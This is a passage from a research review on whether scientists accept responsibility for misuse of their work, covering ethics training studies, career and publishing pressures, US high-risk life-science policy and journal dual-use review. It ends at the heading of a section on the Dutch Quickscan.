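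Thirty-two respondents had discussed dual-use research or codes of conduct with managers, researchers or members of a biosafety committee. Ten of them said the PNNL training had led to this, while twice as many credited new guidelines or their own reading. These discussions may do some good even if nobody changes an experiment as a result.

Awareness training tries to help people notice dangers, but noticing a danger did not always lead respondents to report it. Three had at some point reviewed a manuscript that they thought could threaten national security, and none of them told the editor. The reviews may have taken place before the training, so they don't show that it failed.

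### Engineering students during their degrees

Following the same people over several years is a better way to find out whether education changes attitudes. *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), by the sociologist Erin Cech, followed more than 300 engineering students at four American colleges. Cech asked how important they considered professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, understanding how people use machines, and social consciousness. On average, their concern for public welfare fell during their degrees.

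Cech attributes the decline to a "culture of disengagement" that rests on three beliefs: that engineers can and should keep politics out of their work, that technical skills are more valuable than social ones, and that success in society depends mostly on merit, which makes inequality seem fair or at least not an engineer's concern. A student who absorbs these beliefs may know that people use voice cloning for fraud and still not regard the fraud as an engineering problem.

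If Cech is right, an ethics course has to compete with everything else that students learn about what counts as engineering. She also found that students cared more about public welfare if their programmes emphasised ethical and social issues. This is a correlation, and students who care about such issues may choose those programmes or notice the emphasis more. The decline may also have causes outside the classroom, since people change a good deal between 18 and 22 whatever they study.

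Angela Bielefeldt and Nathan Canney found a more mixed pattern in *Changes in the Social Responsibility Attitudes of Engineering Students Over Time* (2016). They surveyed mechanical, civil and environmental engineering students at five institutions in September 2012, April 2013 and March 2014, asking about a duty to help individuals and society through engineering. Over those 18 months, 57 per cent of students did not change significantly, 23 per cent became less committed to this duty and 20 per cent became more committed.

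The two studies may not conflict. Cech followed students through their degrees, while Bielefeldt and Canney followed them for 18 months, and a slow decline would be harder to see in that time. Bielefeldt and Canney also counted the students whose attitudes changed significantly, so a small drop in everyone's attitude could leave most students in the unchanged group.

In Bielefeldt and Canney's study, the students whose feelings of responsibility declined had started with stronger feelings than the rest. They were also less likely to say that courses had influenced their views, and more likely to have cut back on volunteering. Courses and volunteering may protect students from disillusionment, but there are other possible explanations. People who give unusually high answers in one survey tend to give more ordinary ones in the next, because their first answers were partly luck or mood. And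 a student who is losing interest in helping others will probably volunteer less, so the decline may have caused the change in volunteering.

Neither study measured conduct, and neither asked about deliberate misuse. An engineer might want very much to help society and never think about criminals.

### Twelve weeks with COVID-19 researchers

Some social scientists have tried talking regularly to researchers while they work, instead of teaching them in a classroom. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration* (Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn, 2026) describes an attempt in Germany, where a public health researcher held weekly sessions with early-career scientists on a large COVID-19 project. In each session, a scientist chose an upcoming decision and described the relevant considerations, the alternatives and the possible outcomes. The public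 health researcher asked questions but tried not to suggest values or answers. Five scientists began and one dropped out for lack of time, leaving four after 12 weeks.

Yaddanapudi and colleagues compared interviews from before and after the sessions. One scientist at first saw communicating with the public as lost laboratory time, but by the end found it gave them confidence and planned to present results at an open day. Another first named project partners and companies as stakeholders, and later added anyone who uses public spaces. There were also a few changes in conduct. One scientist redistributed project money within a research group, and another looked for ways to make a product cheaper.

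The study had only four participants and no comparison group, so it can't show how much of this the sessions caused. Young scientists would learn a lot during 12 weeks of a pandemic even without the sessions. The person who asked the questions also helped to interpret the answers, and Yaddanapudi and colleagues acknowledge that she may have steered the conversation towards subjects that seemed promising. They didn't follow the scientists beyond the 12 weeks.

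The sessions also show that reflecting on society is different from reflecting on misuse. When asked about the social aspects of the work before the sessions, one scientist mentioned the security of the facility. Yaddanapudi and colleagues treat this answer as narrow and welcome the same scientist's later remarks about benefiting society. Those remarks probably do take a broader view of the work, but they don't mention security, which was the closest any of the quoted answers came to misuse. Anyone who wants researchers to consider misuse probably has to ask about it specifically.

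### Discussions inside laboratories

In 2020, Dena Plemmons, Kevin Esterling and their colleagues published one of the few randomised trials of research ethics training. They randomly assigned laboratories at two American universities to hold structured discussions of authorship and data management or to serve as a control group. Random assignment largely removes the bias that arises when keen people choose more training. About four months later, members of the discussion laboratories reported better conversations about ethics and a stronger sense that such conversations were relevant to their work.

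These are changes in attitude and in how people perceived their colleagues. Plemmons, Esterling and Gunsalus (2026) acknowledge in *Deliberative Lab Communication and the Practice of Ethical Science* that the trial did not examine whether better discussion changed research practices. Their new study, at the University of Illinois, was partly meant to examine that question.

This study was not randomised. The university emailed 968 principal investigators, of whom 51 expressed interest, and 19 laboratories took part. The members of each laboratory spent about 90 minutes discussing how to manage their data, with a facilitator who asked questions but gave no advice. Altogether, 107 people answered at least one of two surveys, the first a few weeks before the discussion and the second about four months after it.

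Plemmons and colleagues estimated the effect by subtracting the change in scores in the earlier trial's control group from the change in the Illinois laboratories. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Their results were close to those of the randomised trial, which makes both more believable. However, only 2 per cent of the laboratories they approached took part, and people in those laboratories probably already liked to talk about ethics.

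One of their scales comes close to measuring acceptance of responsibility. It includes an item on whether seeking out laboratory colleagues to discuss ethical research practices "is your responsibility as a scientist". Agreeing means accepting a duty to discuss ethics, which is easier than accepting a duty to restrict or delay one's work.

After the discussion, participants were also more likely to say that conversations in their laboratory had changed their views on ethics, and a larger share said that their laboratory had a data management plan. Plemmons and colleagues put the probability that the increase was real at 99 per cent for the first result and 93 per cent for the second. These probabilities do not measure the size of the increases. The laboratories had not written new plans, so members had probably just become aware of existing ones.

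Plemmons and colleagues think most research ethics training is too far removed from daily work, because students take it alone, online or in a classroom, to satisfy a requirement. Scientists may not agree, since 26 of the 32 people at the national laboratories who stated a preference wanted any future training on misuse to be online. Online training is cheap and reaches everyone, but it can't produce the kind of conversation that the laboratory trial tested.

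### Courses and their lasting effects

Ethics courses for scientists seem to have some effect on average. In *Are Ethics Training Programs Improving?* (2017), Logan Watts and colleagues combined 66 studies covering 106 courses and 10,069 participants. They concluded that courses had become more effective since a 2009 meta-analysis by Alison Antes and colleagues, which had found modest benefits. A meta-analysis averages many studies, so chance affects it much less than it affects a single small study. But it can only cover the outcomes those studies measured, which in this field are mostly results from tests and questionnaires about research integrity.

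In an experiment reported in Relias Media's *Interventions Aim to Promote Ethical Research Practices*, a one-hour course led psychology graduate students to judge questionable research practices as less ethical than before, although they had already seemed to understand which practices were questionable. The researchers, Donald Sacco and Mitch Brown, did not yet know whether a longer course would change attitudes in the long term.

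Applying ethics training at work is harder than learning it. *Effects of a novel responsible conduct of research training* (2026) compares a standard course with a revised version that taught strategies for professional decisions. People who took the revised course scored higher on a test of decision-making. Some also received extra help with applying the strategies at work, and most of those interviewed said it made them more reflective. But they did not report using the strategies more than people without the extra help. This is fairly discouraging, since people tend to overstate how much they use what they were taught.

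Participants who had scored badly before the course were still doing better six months after it, a longer follow-up than in most studies. Some of that gain may be regression to the mean, because people who score badly on one test usually do somewhat better on the next even without teaching. The courses also teach material only distantly related to misuse. A researcher can become very good at resolving authorship disputes, for example, without ever considering who might download her model.

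Computer science departments have more reason to teach about misuse directly, and some now include short ethics modules in technical courses. At Harvard, for example, philosophers help teach classes on the ethical problems that the course material raises. *Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses* (2022), by Diane Horton, Sheila McIlraith and colleagues, found that students who took similar modules at the University of Toronto became more interested in ethics and more confident that they could deal with ethical issues.

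Both are attitudes, and confidence is hard to interpret. A more confident student may be better at spotting possible misuse, or may just feel better about her judgement. A more direct test would be to give students a plan for a voice-cloning model some months after the training, without mentioning ethics, and count how many bring up fraud. It would be better still to check whether they restrict access to something they have built.

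### Ignorance or incentives

Most of this teaching assumes that researchers neglect misuse because they don't know enough about it. Critics call this a *deficit* explanation and object that it blames ignorance for what incentives cause. Dando and Rappert's own seminars provide some of the best evidence for the objection. One participant said, "Nowadays if you don't publish you don't get any more money". Another imagined that the mousepox researchers had known they probably shouldn't publish but did so anyway because they had put in so much work, a situation in which more information would not have helped.

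Marris and colleagues base a different criticism on the social scientist Steve Rayner's idea that institutions often maintain ignorance because certain knowledge would make their work harder. They also object to describing dual use as an ethical dilemma for the individual researcher, as if the only problem were what she does with a dangerous result.

They thought the experts on misuse had gaps in their own knowledge. None of the influential reports on synthetic biology that they examined mentioned the tacit knowledge that laboratory work depends on. But British biologists made much the same point in the seminars when they said that publishing the mousepox result did little harm because others would find it so hard to repeat. Dando and Rappert recorded versions of this argument between five and ten times, and a teacher would have been wrong to attribute it to ignorance.

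Incentives don't explain everything either. They may explain why a scientist publishes a result she knows is dangerous, but they don't explain well why nine in ten biologists had never heard of the mousepox experiment, since reading about it harms nobody's career. Career pressure also can't explain why Greene and colleagues' participants thought about accidents more often than about misuse.

Scientists also help to create the incentives. They sit on the committees that award grants, appoint staff and choose papers, and they can't allow for a problem they have never heard of. Rappert and Dando chose departmental seminars partly because the participants would have to carry out any new biosecurity rules together. Pearson (2005) notes in *Education, Outreach & Codes of Conduct* that chemists' organisations likewise hoped informed scientists would advise their governments. Training might therefore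 do more good by changing what departments and funders reward than by changing what each participant does the following week, but none of these evaluations would have detected a change in rewards.

Ignorance and incentives may also interact, and if they do, a trial of training alone could make it look useless. Suppose a funder randomly divides 400 laboratories into four equal groups. One group gets training on misuse, one gets paid time to assess its projects, one gets both and one gets neither. Suppose also that 10 laboratories assess their projects properly in the group that gets neither, 12 in the group with training, 15 in the group with paid time and 40 in the group with both. Training then adds only two laboratories by itself, but 25 when laboratories also get paid time.

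## Career stage, publishing pressure and job security

Researchers often say they pay little attention to misuse because of career pressure, but the phrase covers at least three things. Seniority affects what a researcher can decide, rewards affect what she gains by publishing quickly, and job security affects what she risks by objecting to somebody else's plans. Low seniority, pressure to publish and job insecurity often occur together. A doctoral student, for example, usually has little authority, needs publications and depends on her supervisor. But a tenured professor can still be desperate for a grant, and a retired professor doesn't have to fear an employer but no longer runs a laboratory.

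They also call for different remedies. If the student working on voice cloning wants to postpone her release, she may fail because her supervisor makes the decision, because she needs the paper to find a job, or because she is afraid to argue with him. Protecting her against retaliation would reduce her fear, but she would still need the paper.

### What seniority might change

Senior researchers choose projects, staff and collaborators, so they have the power to act on a duty to consider misuse. They have also had longer to see research turn out in unexpected ways. Other people expect them to take on this duty too. Most American life scientists in the 2007 survey wanted principal investigators to make the first assessment of a project's dual-use potential, and the Hague guidelines give chemistry supervisors a specific duty to prevent harmful use by their staff.

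A junior researcher can sincerely agree that somebody should consider misuse, but leave it to her supervisor. That is often sensible, but she may know the details of the work before he does. For example, the supervisor of a student working on voice cloning may never have run her code. If she assumes that he has thought about fraud, and he assumes that she would have mentioned any problem, neither of them will consider it.

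A written duty can make researchers act, but it can also lead them to think they need do nothing else. *Adopting Safe-by-Design in Science and Engineering Academia* reports interviews with researchers about safety, which universities usually handle through a hierarchy of people who make, follow and enforce rules. One participant thought these rules might make it unnecessary for a fundamental scientist to think about safety, because anyone who followed them was already considering it "by definition".

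### Age and seniority outside biology

Faculty in Greene and colleagues' survey met their own standards more often than other researchers did, but the survey included only 19 faculty, all at one university. Larger surveys in other fields don't show that older scientists accept more responsibility.

*Scientists' Ethical Obligations and Social Responsibility for Nanotechnology Research* (Corley, Kim and Scheufele, 2015) analysed a 2011 postal survey of 444 highly cited American nanoscientists. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They mostly rejected the claim that scientists "are responsible for the misuse of their discoveries by other people" (average 1.85). They were much more divided over whether scientists, as members of society, share responsibility for any use or misuse (average 3.11). Respondents may have read both statements as being about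 blame rather than a duty to consider misuse beforehand.

Age predicted neither answer once Corley and colleagues controlled for gender, type of employer, attention to the media and opinions about nanotechnology. Scientists who were 12 years older (one standard deviation) scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher on the first statement and 0.01 higher on the second. Chance could move such figures by about 0.1 in either direction in a sample of this size, so age probably has little connection with these opinions among leading nanoscientists. Older respondents were slightly more willing to let the authorities make scientists respect ethical standards, but accepting supervision is different from accepting responsibility. None of these statistical models explained more than about 7 per cent of the variation in answers.

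The survey could easily have missed a difference between students and professors. Its organisers left out graduate students and anyone whose work had fewer than 39 citations over two years, so even the youngest respondents were already successful and probably had more say over their research than most people their age.

*Social Responsibility* (Wyndham, Albro and colleagues, 2015) included more junior people in its survey. The online questionnaire, circulated for the AAAS in 2013, received 2,153 usable responses from scientists, engineers and health professionals, about 18 per cent of them students or postdocs. Eighty-two per cent considered it important for scientists to take steps to prevent others from using their work inappropriately, the lowest figure for any of the ten duties listed. Answers to this question did not differ notably by age.

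The AAAS distributed the questionnaire through social media, mailing lists and scientific societies, so people who cared about responsibility were probably more likely to answer. If most uninterested people of all ages ignored it, the survey could have missed a real difference between age groups. Age is also a poor measure of rank, because many 50-year-old researchers have never run a laboratory.

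Senior scientists may also accept a duty but insist that they cannot carry it alone. Wäscher and colleagues (2020), in *I Don't Want to Do Anything Bad*, interviewed senior scientists about their role in society. The interviewees said that scientists could not by themselves determine the general direction of science or the useful application of their research, and that other groups in society had to share these responsibilities. This shifts less responsibility to others than leaving everything to politicians would, but the groups still have to agree on who does what. The study included no junior scientists, so it can't show whether this attitude comes with seniority.

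### Life scientists in Vienna

*I am Primarily Paid for Publishing…* (Sigl, Felt and Fochler, 2020) gives the most detailed account of how career conditions affect researchers' sense of responsibility. It draws on group discussions and interviews with 112 people at six life-science institutions in Vienna between 2016 and 2018. Ninety-seven took part in 11 group discussions, each lasting about three hours. The team also interviewed 13 doctoral students from these groups and 15 heads of laboratories who had not attended one. Participants chose cards with statements they agreed or disagreed with, such as that scientists should follow only their curiosity, and explained their choices.

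Participants most readily accepted a duty to do careful, reproducible research. Fewer mentioned a duty to communicate with society, by which they usually meant teaching the public rather than listening to it. They disagreed most about taking society's problems and concerns into account when choosing research, which most of them considered a matter of personal taste. They talked more about whether research should be useful than about whether somebody might misuse it, but their reasons apply to both.

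Many participants left the effects of research for other people to consider, because they thought basic scientists produce knowledge and somebody else applies it. They also put off considering the effects because they thought the uses of a result become clear only after publication. One laboratory head said that the consequences were so often difficult to anticipate that "we have no reason to think about this". Some researchers expected to consider society's concerns only once they had a permanent job.

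When a doctoral student said that all research could benefit society in the long run, a master's student brought up nuclear weapons. A postdoc replied that science was neutral and politicians decided how to apply it. The master's student answered that scientists could predict some of the uses and that you "cannot just wash your hands". Those who agreed with the master's student were a minority in every discussion.

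A laboratory head made the remark in the paper's title. He said he was paid above all for publishing, that everything else took time away from it, and that he could not pursue the "luxurious question" of whether his research had wider implications. Sigl and colleagues conclude that by rewarding researchers mainly for papers and grants, institutions discourage them from taking on duties to society.

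Publishing pressure may partly explain why participants disowned their duties to society, but it can't be the only reason. Participants complained that the same pressure made it harder to handle data carefully, and one postdoc said that researchers had to produce "black and white results" to survive. Yet they still regarded careful work as their most important duty. Another reason may be that they regularly practised carefulness, for example in lab meetings where they argued over raw data, but could name almost no comparable occasion for discussing the uses of their work. Regular practice may help researchers to keep recognising a duty as theirs, even when pressure leads them to neglect it.

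### Those who leave and those who trained earlier

In Vienna, master's students and some doctoral students found it more natural than their seniors did to connect research with society's problems. This counts against the idea that researchers take up wider concerns once their careers are safe. Sigl and colleagues advise caution about the difference, which was small, and the groups included only eight master's students. But the true difference could be larger, because six of the groups mixed students with laboratory heads, and students may have been reluctant to contradict their bosses.

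This does not necessarily conflict with the better record of the faculty in Greene's study, because the two studies measured different things. Greene and colleagues asked about particular risks, while the Austrian participants discussed what science is for. A professor who thinks society should leave scientists alone might still check her own virus experiments regularly.

Sigl and colleagues suspect that years in research institutions change people's attitudes. They cite an earlier study by Fochler and colleagues, which found that life-science doctoral students judged research by a wider range of values than postdocs did, and that postdocs seemed less able to prioritize society's needs. But neither study followed people from one career stage to the next, so the difference may come from who leaves, as with hazardous fields. Doctoral students who care most about society's problems may go to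 hospitals, charities or government, while those who care most about publishing stay.

The two groups also trained at different times. By the 2010s Austria had paid for research into the social effects of genetics, and European funders were asking about responsibility. Many laboratory heads had trained before then and may have kept the ideas they learned as students. If so, today's master's students will still connect research with society's problems when they run laboratories.

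Wyndham and colleagues found a difference in the opposite direction. When respondents could add responsibilities in their own words, only people over 50 mentioned human rights. The researchers ask whether older scientists were more conscious of human rights because they had lived through debates about nuclear weapons and Agent Orange, the herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. But very few people mentioned human rights, and people over 50 wrote more than half of all comments. The explanation is also suspect because a generational history could be found for either result. Older scientists remember Vietnam, and younger ones have grown up with responsibility policies.

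### A race between two laboratories

The head of one Viennese laboratory complained that science needs marathon runners but rewards sprinters. When laboratories compete to publish first, a researcher may skip a misuse review even if she thinks everyone would be better off if all of them did one.

Suppose two laboratories are about to publish the same result, and a misuse review would delay either of them by two months. If they publish together, each gets 6 points of credit. If one publishes first, it gets 10 points and the other gets 2. The review itself costs a laboratory 1 point in staff time. If either laboratory publishes without a review, some dangerous details become public, and both lose 6 points, because both would regret the harm and their field would get a bad name. This table shows what one laboratory ends up with, depending on what it and its rival do:

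| | Rival reviews | Rival skips the review |
|---|---|---|
| This laboratory reviews | 5 | −5 |
| This laboratory skips the review | 4 | 0 |

Both laboratories would rather that everyone reviewed, since each then gets 5 points instead of 0. A laboratory that is sure its rival will review should review too, because it gets 5 points instead of 4. But if it expects the rival to skip the review, it should skip too, because otherwise it loses the race and the dangerous details come out anyway.

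Even a fairly trusting laboratory will skip the review. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its rival will review, it can expect 3 points on average from reviewing and 3.2 from skipping. Reviewing is the better choice only if it is more than 83 per cent confident that its rival will review too. An observer who saw both laboratories skip the review might conclude that neither cared about misuse, although each would gladly have reviewed if it could have trusted the other to do the same.

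The result depends on how much the laboratories care about misuse. If each loses only 3 points when dangerous details are released, a laboratory gets 7 points for skipping the review when its rival reviews, compared with 5 for reviewing. When the rival skips, it gets 3 points for skipping and −2 for reviewing. So it should skip whatever it expects the rival to do, even if the rival promises to review. Both would still prefer that everyone reviewed, but they would need someone to enforce it.

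Smaller rewards for publishing first would help in either case. Suppose journals and employers gave both laboratories 6 points as long as they published within a few months of each other. Reviewing would then become the better choice once a laboratory was 17 per cent confident in its rival with the original loss of 6 points, or 33 per cent confident with the smaller loss. *PLOS Biology* has a policy of this kind and still considers a paper that arrives up to six months after a rival has published the same finding, but employers may not make the same allowance.

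The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that a review works. It also ignores the possibility that a review ends with a decision not to publish, which would set the laboratory back much more than a delay. None of the studies above found a laboratory skipping a review because of a rival. Still, the example shows why telling researchers that their colleagues care about misuse might not be enough unless they also believe those colleagues will accept the delay.

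### Supporting a research group

Publishing pressure can set duty against ambition, but laboratory heads also publish to keep other people employed. *Health, wealth and behavioural change* points out that a principal investigator has to find the money for his own salary and his team's wages, and also has to answer to the taxpayers who fund the research. A two-month delay might cost the voice-cloning student's supervisor a grant that pays two postdocs, and he could reasonably feel that he owes them something too.

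Scientists who pay little attention to official talk of responsibility may still take responsibility seriously. In *Nothing really responsible goes on here*, a study of publicly funded scientists by Sigl and colleagues, most participants thought policies on responsible research were irrelevant to them. But they described responsibilities of their own, including producing sound science and taking care of employees. The study also found that competition and businesslike university management often affected how they carried out these responsibilities.

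If laboratory heads feel pressure to publish partly out of loyalty to their staff, appeals to their conscience may have little effect, because they already feel that publishing is the right thing to do. A funder could help more by extending a grant for as long as the review takes, so that nobody loses a salary because of it.

Who funds researchers seems to matter less than the terms of the funding, although the evidence for this is weak. Wyndham and colleagues found no pattern by funding source in how respondents rated their responsibilities. Of the respondents, 62 per cent depended mainly on government money, 14 per cent on non-profit organisations and 10 per cent on industry. But two researchers with government grants can be in very different positions, for example if one grant lasts ten years and the other is about to end.

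### How safely a researcher can object

A researcher without job security may recognise a danger and accept that she should act, but still keep quiet. Doctoral students need references from their supervisors, and postdocs need their supervisors to renew their contracts. Someone on a work visa could also have to leave the country. In the United States, a person with an H-1B visa, which many technology companies use to employ foreign specialists, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave.

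Job insecurity probably affects what researchers do more than what they believe, since agreeing with a statement in an anonymous survey is safe. But researchers who can never act on a duty may eventually decide that it isn't theirs, because that is more comfortable than continuing to feel guilty. If that happens often, insecurity would also reduce acceptance of responsibility.

Software workers mention insecurity as a reason for not acting on ethical concerns. For *It's About Power* (2023), David Widder, Derrick Zhen and colleagues collected the ethical concerns of 115 survey respondents and interviewed 21 software engineers. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to military work and surveillance. Participants often failed to resolve them because of their employers' incentives or their own insecurity, including worries about money and immigration status. Even engineers in relatively good positions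 often lacked the power to change anything.

These are people's own explanations, and some may have cited fear of dismissal because it is a more sympathetic reason for silence than indifference. The study also didn't compare otherwise similar engineers with and without secure jobs, so it can't show that security predicts speaking up. The examples of AI company employees who have protested in public can't show this either, because nobody knows how many of their colleagues had the same worries and said nothing, or what visas and savings they had.

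People who can't object openly sometimes resist quietly. The engineer whose client wanted to monitor garment workers never had to confront anyone, because her team let the project slide. A survey limited to formal complaints would record her as having done nothing. Workers with insecure jobs may therefore resist more often than they seem to, but working slowly doesn't help when someone needs to be told about a danger.

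Answers to Wyndham and colleagues' questionnaire suggest that having no boss to fear isn't enough to make people take responsibility. Among self-employed respondents, and among those who were retired or out of work, more than 10 per cent rated at least half of the ten responsibilities "not very important". Among government and health-care employees, fewer than 10 per cent gave that answer about any of them. If fear were what stopped researchers from accepting responsibility, those without an employer should have accepted more of it. Wyndham and colleagues suggest that institutions in government and health care may influence how employees see their responsibilities. However, there were only about 86 self-employed respondents and 69 who were retired or out of work, and some of those without jobs were presumably hoping to find one.

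Three manuscript reviewers at American national laboratories did not tell editors about their security worries. They had little reason to fear retaliation, because journals usually hide reviewers' names from authors and an editor has little power over a reviewer's job. Three people are too few to support a general claim, but these three probably kept quiet for some other reason. They may have thought the editor was responsible for noticing security problems, or not known what an editor could do about them.

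Randomly giving some researchers secure jobs would show whether security makes them more likely to accept responsibility for misuse, but such an experiment is unlikely to be funded. It would be cheaper to ask the same researchers every year whether they had worried about misuse and whether they had told anyone, then compare their answers before and after they gained security. Tenure would be a poor event to study because it usually brings more authority and less need to publish as well as more security. Permanent residence would be better because a foreign postdoc who receives it can object more safely but still has the same supervisor and needs just as many papers.

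## Ethics review, publication rules and workplace norms

An institution can make dealing with misuse part of a researcher's job or let her leave it to someone else, and sometimes the same procedure does both. A question about misuse on a review form may prompt her to think about it briefly, but once a committee has approved the form, she may feel the matter is closed. Studies of these procedures mostly count what researchers wrote or what reviewers flagged, and very few measure whether anyone felt more responsible afterwards.

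### What ethics boards review

Under federal rules, an American ethics board checks that a study exposes its participants to no unnecessary risk. It also checks that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge the study should produce. Under the same rules, the board should not count the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge among the study's risks.

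This makes the comparison lopsided. The board reviewing the voice-cloning student's project can weigh the benefit of understanding speech better against the inconvenience to her volunteers. It can't count fraud as a risk, because fraud would come from applying the results, so any approval it gives is decided without weighing that misuse.

One reasonable argument for the restriction is that, without it, a board could block a study of drug users because its members disliked the policies the findings might support. Another is that board members tend to know more about consent and medical risk than about crime or weapons.

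*The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, by the federal advisory committee SACHRP, notes that many ethics boards regularly consider the risks a study poses to living people other than its participants, and recommends that boards try to reduce those risks. This would presumably cover the family of a volunteer who catches a virus in a vaccine trial, but probably not the pensioners, whom the student's research harms only after a gang applies it. A researcher who studies no people, as is common in machine learning, may never deal with an ethics board.

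### American rules on dangerous biology

Life scientists have rules about misuse, and in the United States these have changed twice in two years. A 2024 government policy was due to take effect in May 2025. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on an October 2024 workshop where 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers tried to work out what the policy meant. Participants supported its goals but thought universities could apply the same rules differently. One said that the people in charge of applying the policy "literally don't know how to apply this".

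In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy. The White House approved its replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July. The new policy also replaces the earlier policies of 2012, 2014 and 2017.

The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This means work that makes a microbe or toxin more dangerous in one of seven ways, such as helping it to spread or to evade detection, and that could have serious consequences for society. Research that might turn out this way can get federal money only after an independent body has reviewed it. There are separate restrictions on research abroad. The main duties at home are:

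| Who | Duties |
|---|---|
| Principal investigator | Decide whether a proposal is dangerous or potentially dangerous, and attest to this in writing. Keep checking during the project. If the work may have become dangerous, stop at once and report it within 24 hours. |
| University or company | Certify every application for federal funds. Set up a committee of at least five experts to review risky projects. Train researchers every year. |
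| Funding agency | Check the attestations and look for risky proposals that applicants missed. |
| Independent review body | Advise on potentially dangerous projects, within 90 days if practicable. It may audit up to 25 per cent of negative attestations each year. |

Most American life scientists surveyed in 2007 supported self-assessment and attestation, and federal funding now requires both. An investigator who fails to recognise that her work has become dangerous can lose her grant and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. In Douglas's terms, the government can now penalise negligence as well as recklessness.

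It is too early to know how the White House's new policy on high-risk life sciences research affects scientists' sense of responsibility. The duty is official, and the investigator has to make the first judgement herself, so she can't simply wait for a committee. But three other parties check her answer. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, said that researchers, institutions and funders would all be accountable. Sharing accountability may make each of them a little less careful, because the others are also checking.

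The audits would not catch many mistakes by themselves. Suppose that 1,000 investigators submit attestations and 20 of their projects are potentially dangerous. In the 2007 survey, 30 per cent of the scientists whose work included a listed type of experiment did not consider it dual use. If the investigators on these 20 projects overlook the danger at the same rate, six projects go unreported. Auditing a quarter of the 986 negative attestations means examining about 246 projects to find one or two of the six. Universities and funders might find some of the rest, but protection depends mostly on investigators noticing the danger and admitting it. They have a reason not to admit it, because an investigator who discovers a potential danger halfway through a project has to stop work.

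Investigators also have to use more judgement than before. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) lists the 15 microbes and toxins that the 2012 policy covered, along with seven kinds of effect. The policy didn't apply to work on other agents. The seven effects are nearly the same in 2026, but they now apply to any harmful biological agent, and the investigator has to estimate whether experts would expect the dangerous outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". That should lead more scientists to think about misuse, but it may also reproduce the problem from the Nevada workshop, with cautious universities stopping projects that others would allow. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objects that the government has defined the categories so broadly that stopping such work would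 make the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

Much depends on guidance from each funding agency. One part of the U.S. Government's policy gives agencies 120 days to issue this guidance (until 17 November 2026), while another gives them 180 days (until 16 January 2027). Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that NIH has already identified as potentially dangerous remain paused until it sets its own requirements.

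The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, such as designing a new virus on a computer, unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the virus. Someone who builds software for designing viruses may therefore do the most important part of the work without being subject to a ban.

### Journals

Journals see research when the work is finished and the researcher badly wants to publish it. After the anthrax attacks, 32 editors, mostly American, agreed in 2003 on voluntary guidelines for changing or rejecting papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefit to society. Few other journals seem to have followed. Holtcamp describes a survey by the bioethicist David Resnik and his colleagues, who approached 400 randomly chosen life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, 12 (7.7 per cent) had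 a written policy on dual-use papers, and 5.8 per cent had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use papers without having heard the term, and another apparently thought a dual-use policy meant having two methods of peer review.

The survey is well over a decade old, so it shows only how little the idea had spread by the time of the bird flu controversy. Journals still have no firm duty under the American rules, since the 2026 policy merely suggests that editors consider stricter review for potentially dangerous work.

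Editors are also badly placed to do much. The US advisory board dropped its request to leave details out of the bird flu papers partly for a practical reason. Board member Kenneth Berns told Holtcamp that there was no good international system for giving the missing details to scientists who needed them, and that no agency would take on the job. The journals could either print everything or keep the details from people developing vaccines. Reviewers would have had more options while the experiments were being designed.

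### Why reviews rarely flag anything

In *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, Rappert (2014) asks why formal reviews had found so little research of concern, even though the United States had spent billions of dollars on research into dangerous microbes. The journals of the American Society for Microbiology gave extra security review to three of 16,000 sampled manuscripts. Between 2009 and early 2014, the Wellcome Trust, a large British funder, flagged two grant applications and rejected both because the science was weak. The pattern seems to have continued, as Reason (2025) reports that a later federal panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged.

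Perhaps there was little to find. But the number of flags also depends on who is looking. Holtcamp describes two studies in which NIH investigators went through research documents specifically to look for dual use. They flagged a much larger share than the journals did:

| Documents | Number | Flagged at first screening |
|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology manuscripts, after 2003 | 16,000 | 0.02% |
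| Nature Publishing Group biology manuscripts, 2005–2008 | 74,000 | 0.04% |
| NIH biosafety registrations, 2004–2008 | 734 | 1.6% |
| NIH research progress summaries, 2009 | 3,444 | 2.9% |

The highest rate is more than 70 times the rate at the Nature journals. Some of the difference comes from the kinds of research involved and what each group counted as dual use. A closer review of the 12 or so flagged biosafety registrations found nothing that anyone could readily use to harm the public. So the journals may have missed many papers that deserved a second look without missing any dangerous ones.

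Rappert suggests several other reasons. Reviews usually start with the investigator, who may not recognise misuse and has an interest in not finding it. Reviewers are supposed to estimate what unknown people might do with a result at some unknown time, usually without information about those people's abilities or plans. They also tend to assume research is beneficial and to expect anyone who sees a risk to prove it. Institutions publish so little about their reviews that reviewers can't learn from one another's decisions.

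Rappert's most interesting explanation is that reviewers consider one experiment at a time. Suppose a misuser needs ten pieces of knowledge, and ten papers each supply one. A reviewer who flags only papers that supply at least half of what a misuser needs will pass all ten. Each author can also say, correctly, that her paper added little to what was already public. Rappert would rather ask which lines of research deserve funding. That would move much of the responsibility from individual investigators to funders, who can see the whole programme, though an investigator would still have to notice when her own results were unexpected.

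Scientists can also be more cautious than the formal system. In 2013 researchers who had found what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because it had no known treatment. They consulted several government agencies first, and the journal agreed to publish without the sequence. Later tests showed that an existing antitoxin worked, so the precaution may have been unnecessary, but the researchers couldn't have known that. A count of rejected papers would not include this case or most of the changes that American life scientists reported in 2007.

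### The Dutch Quickscan

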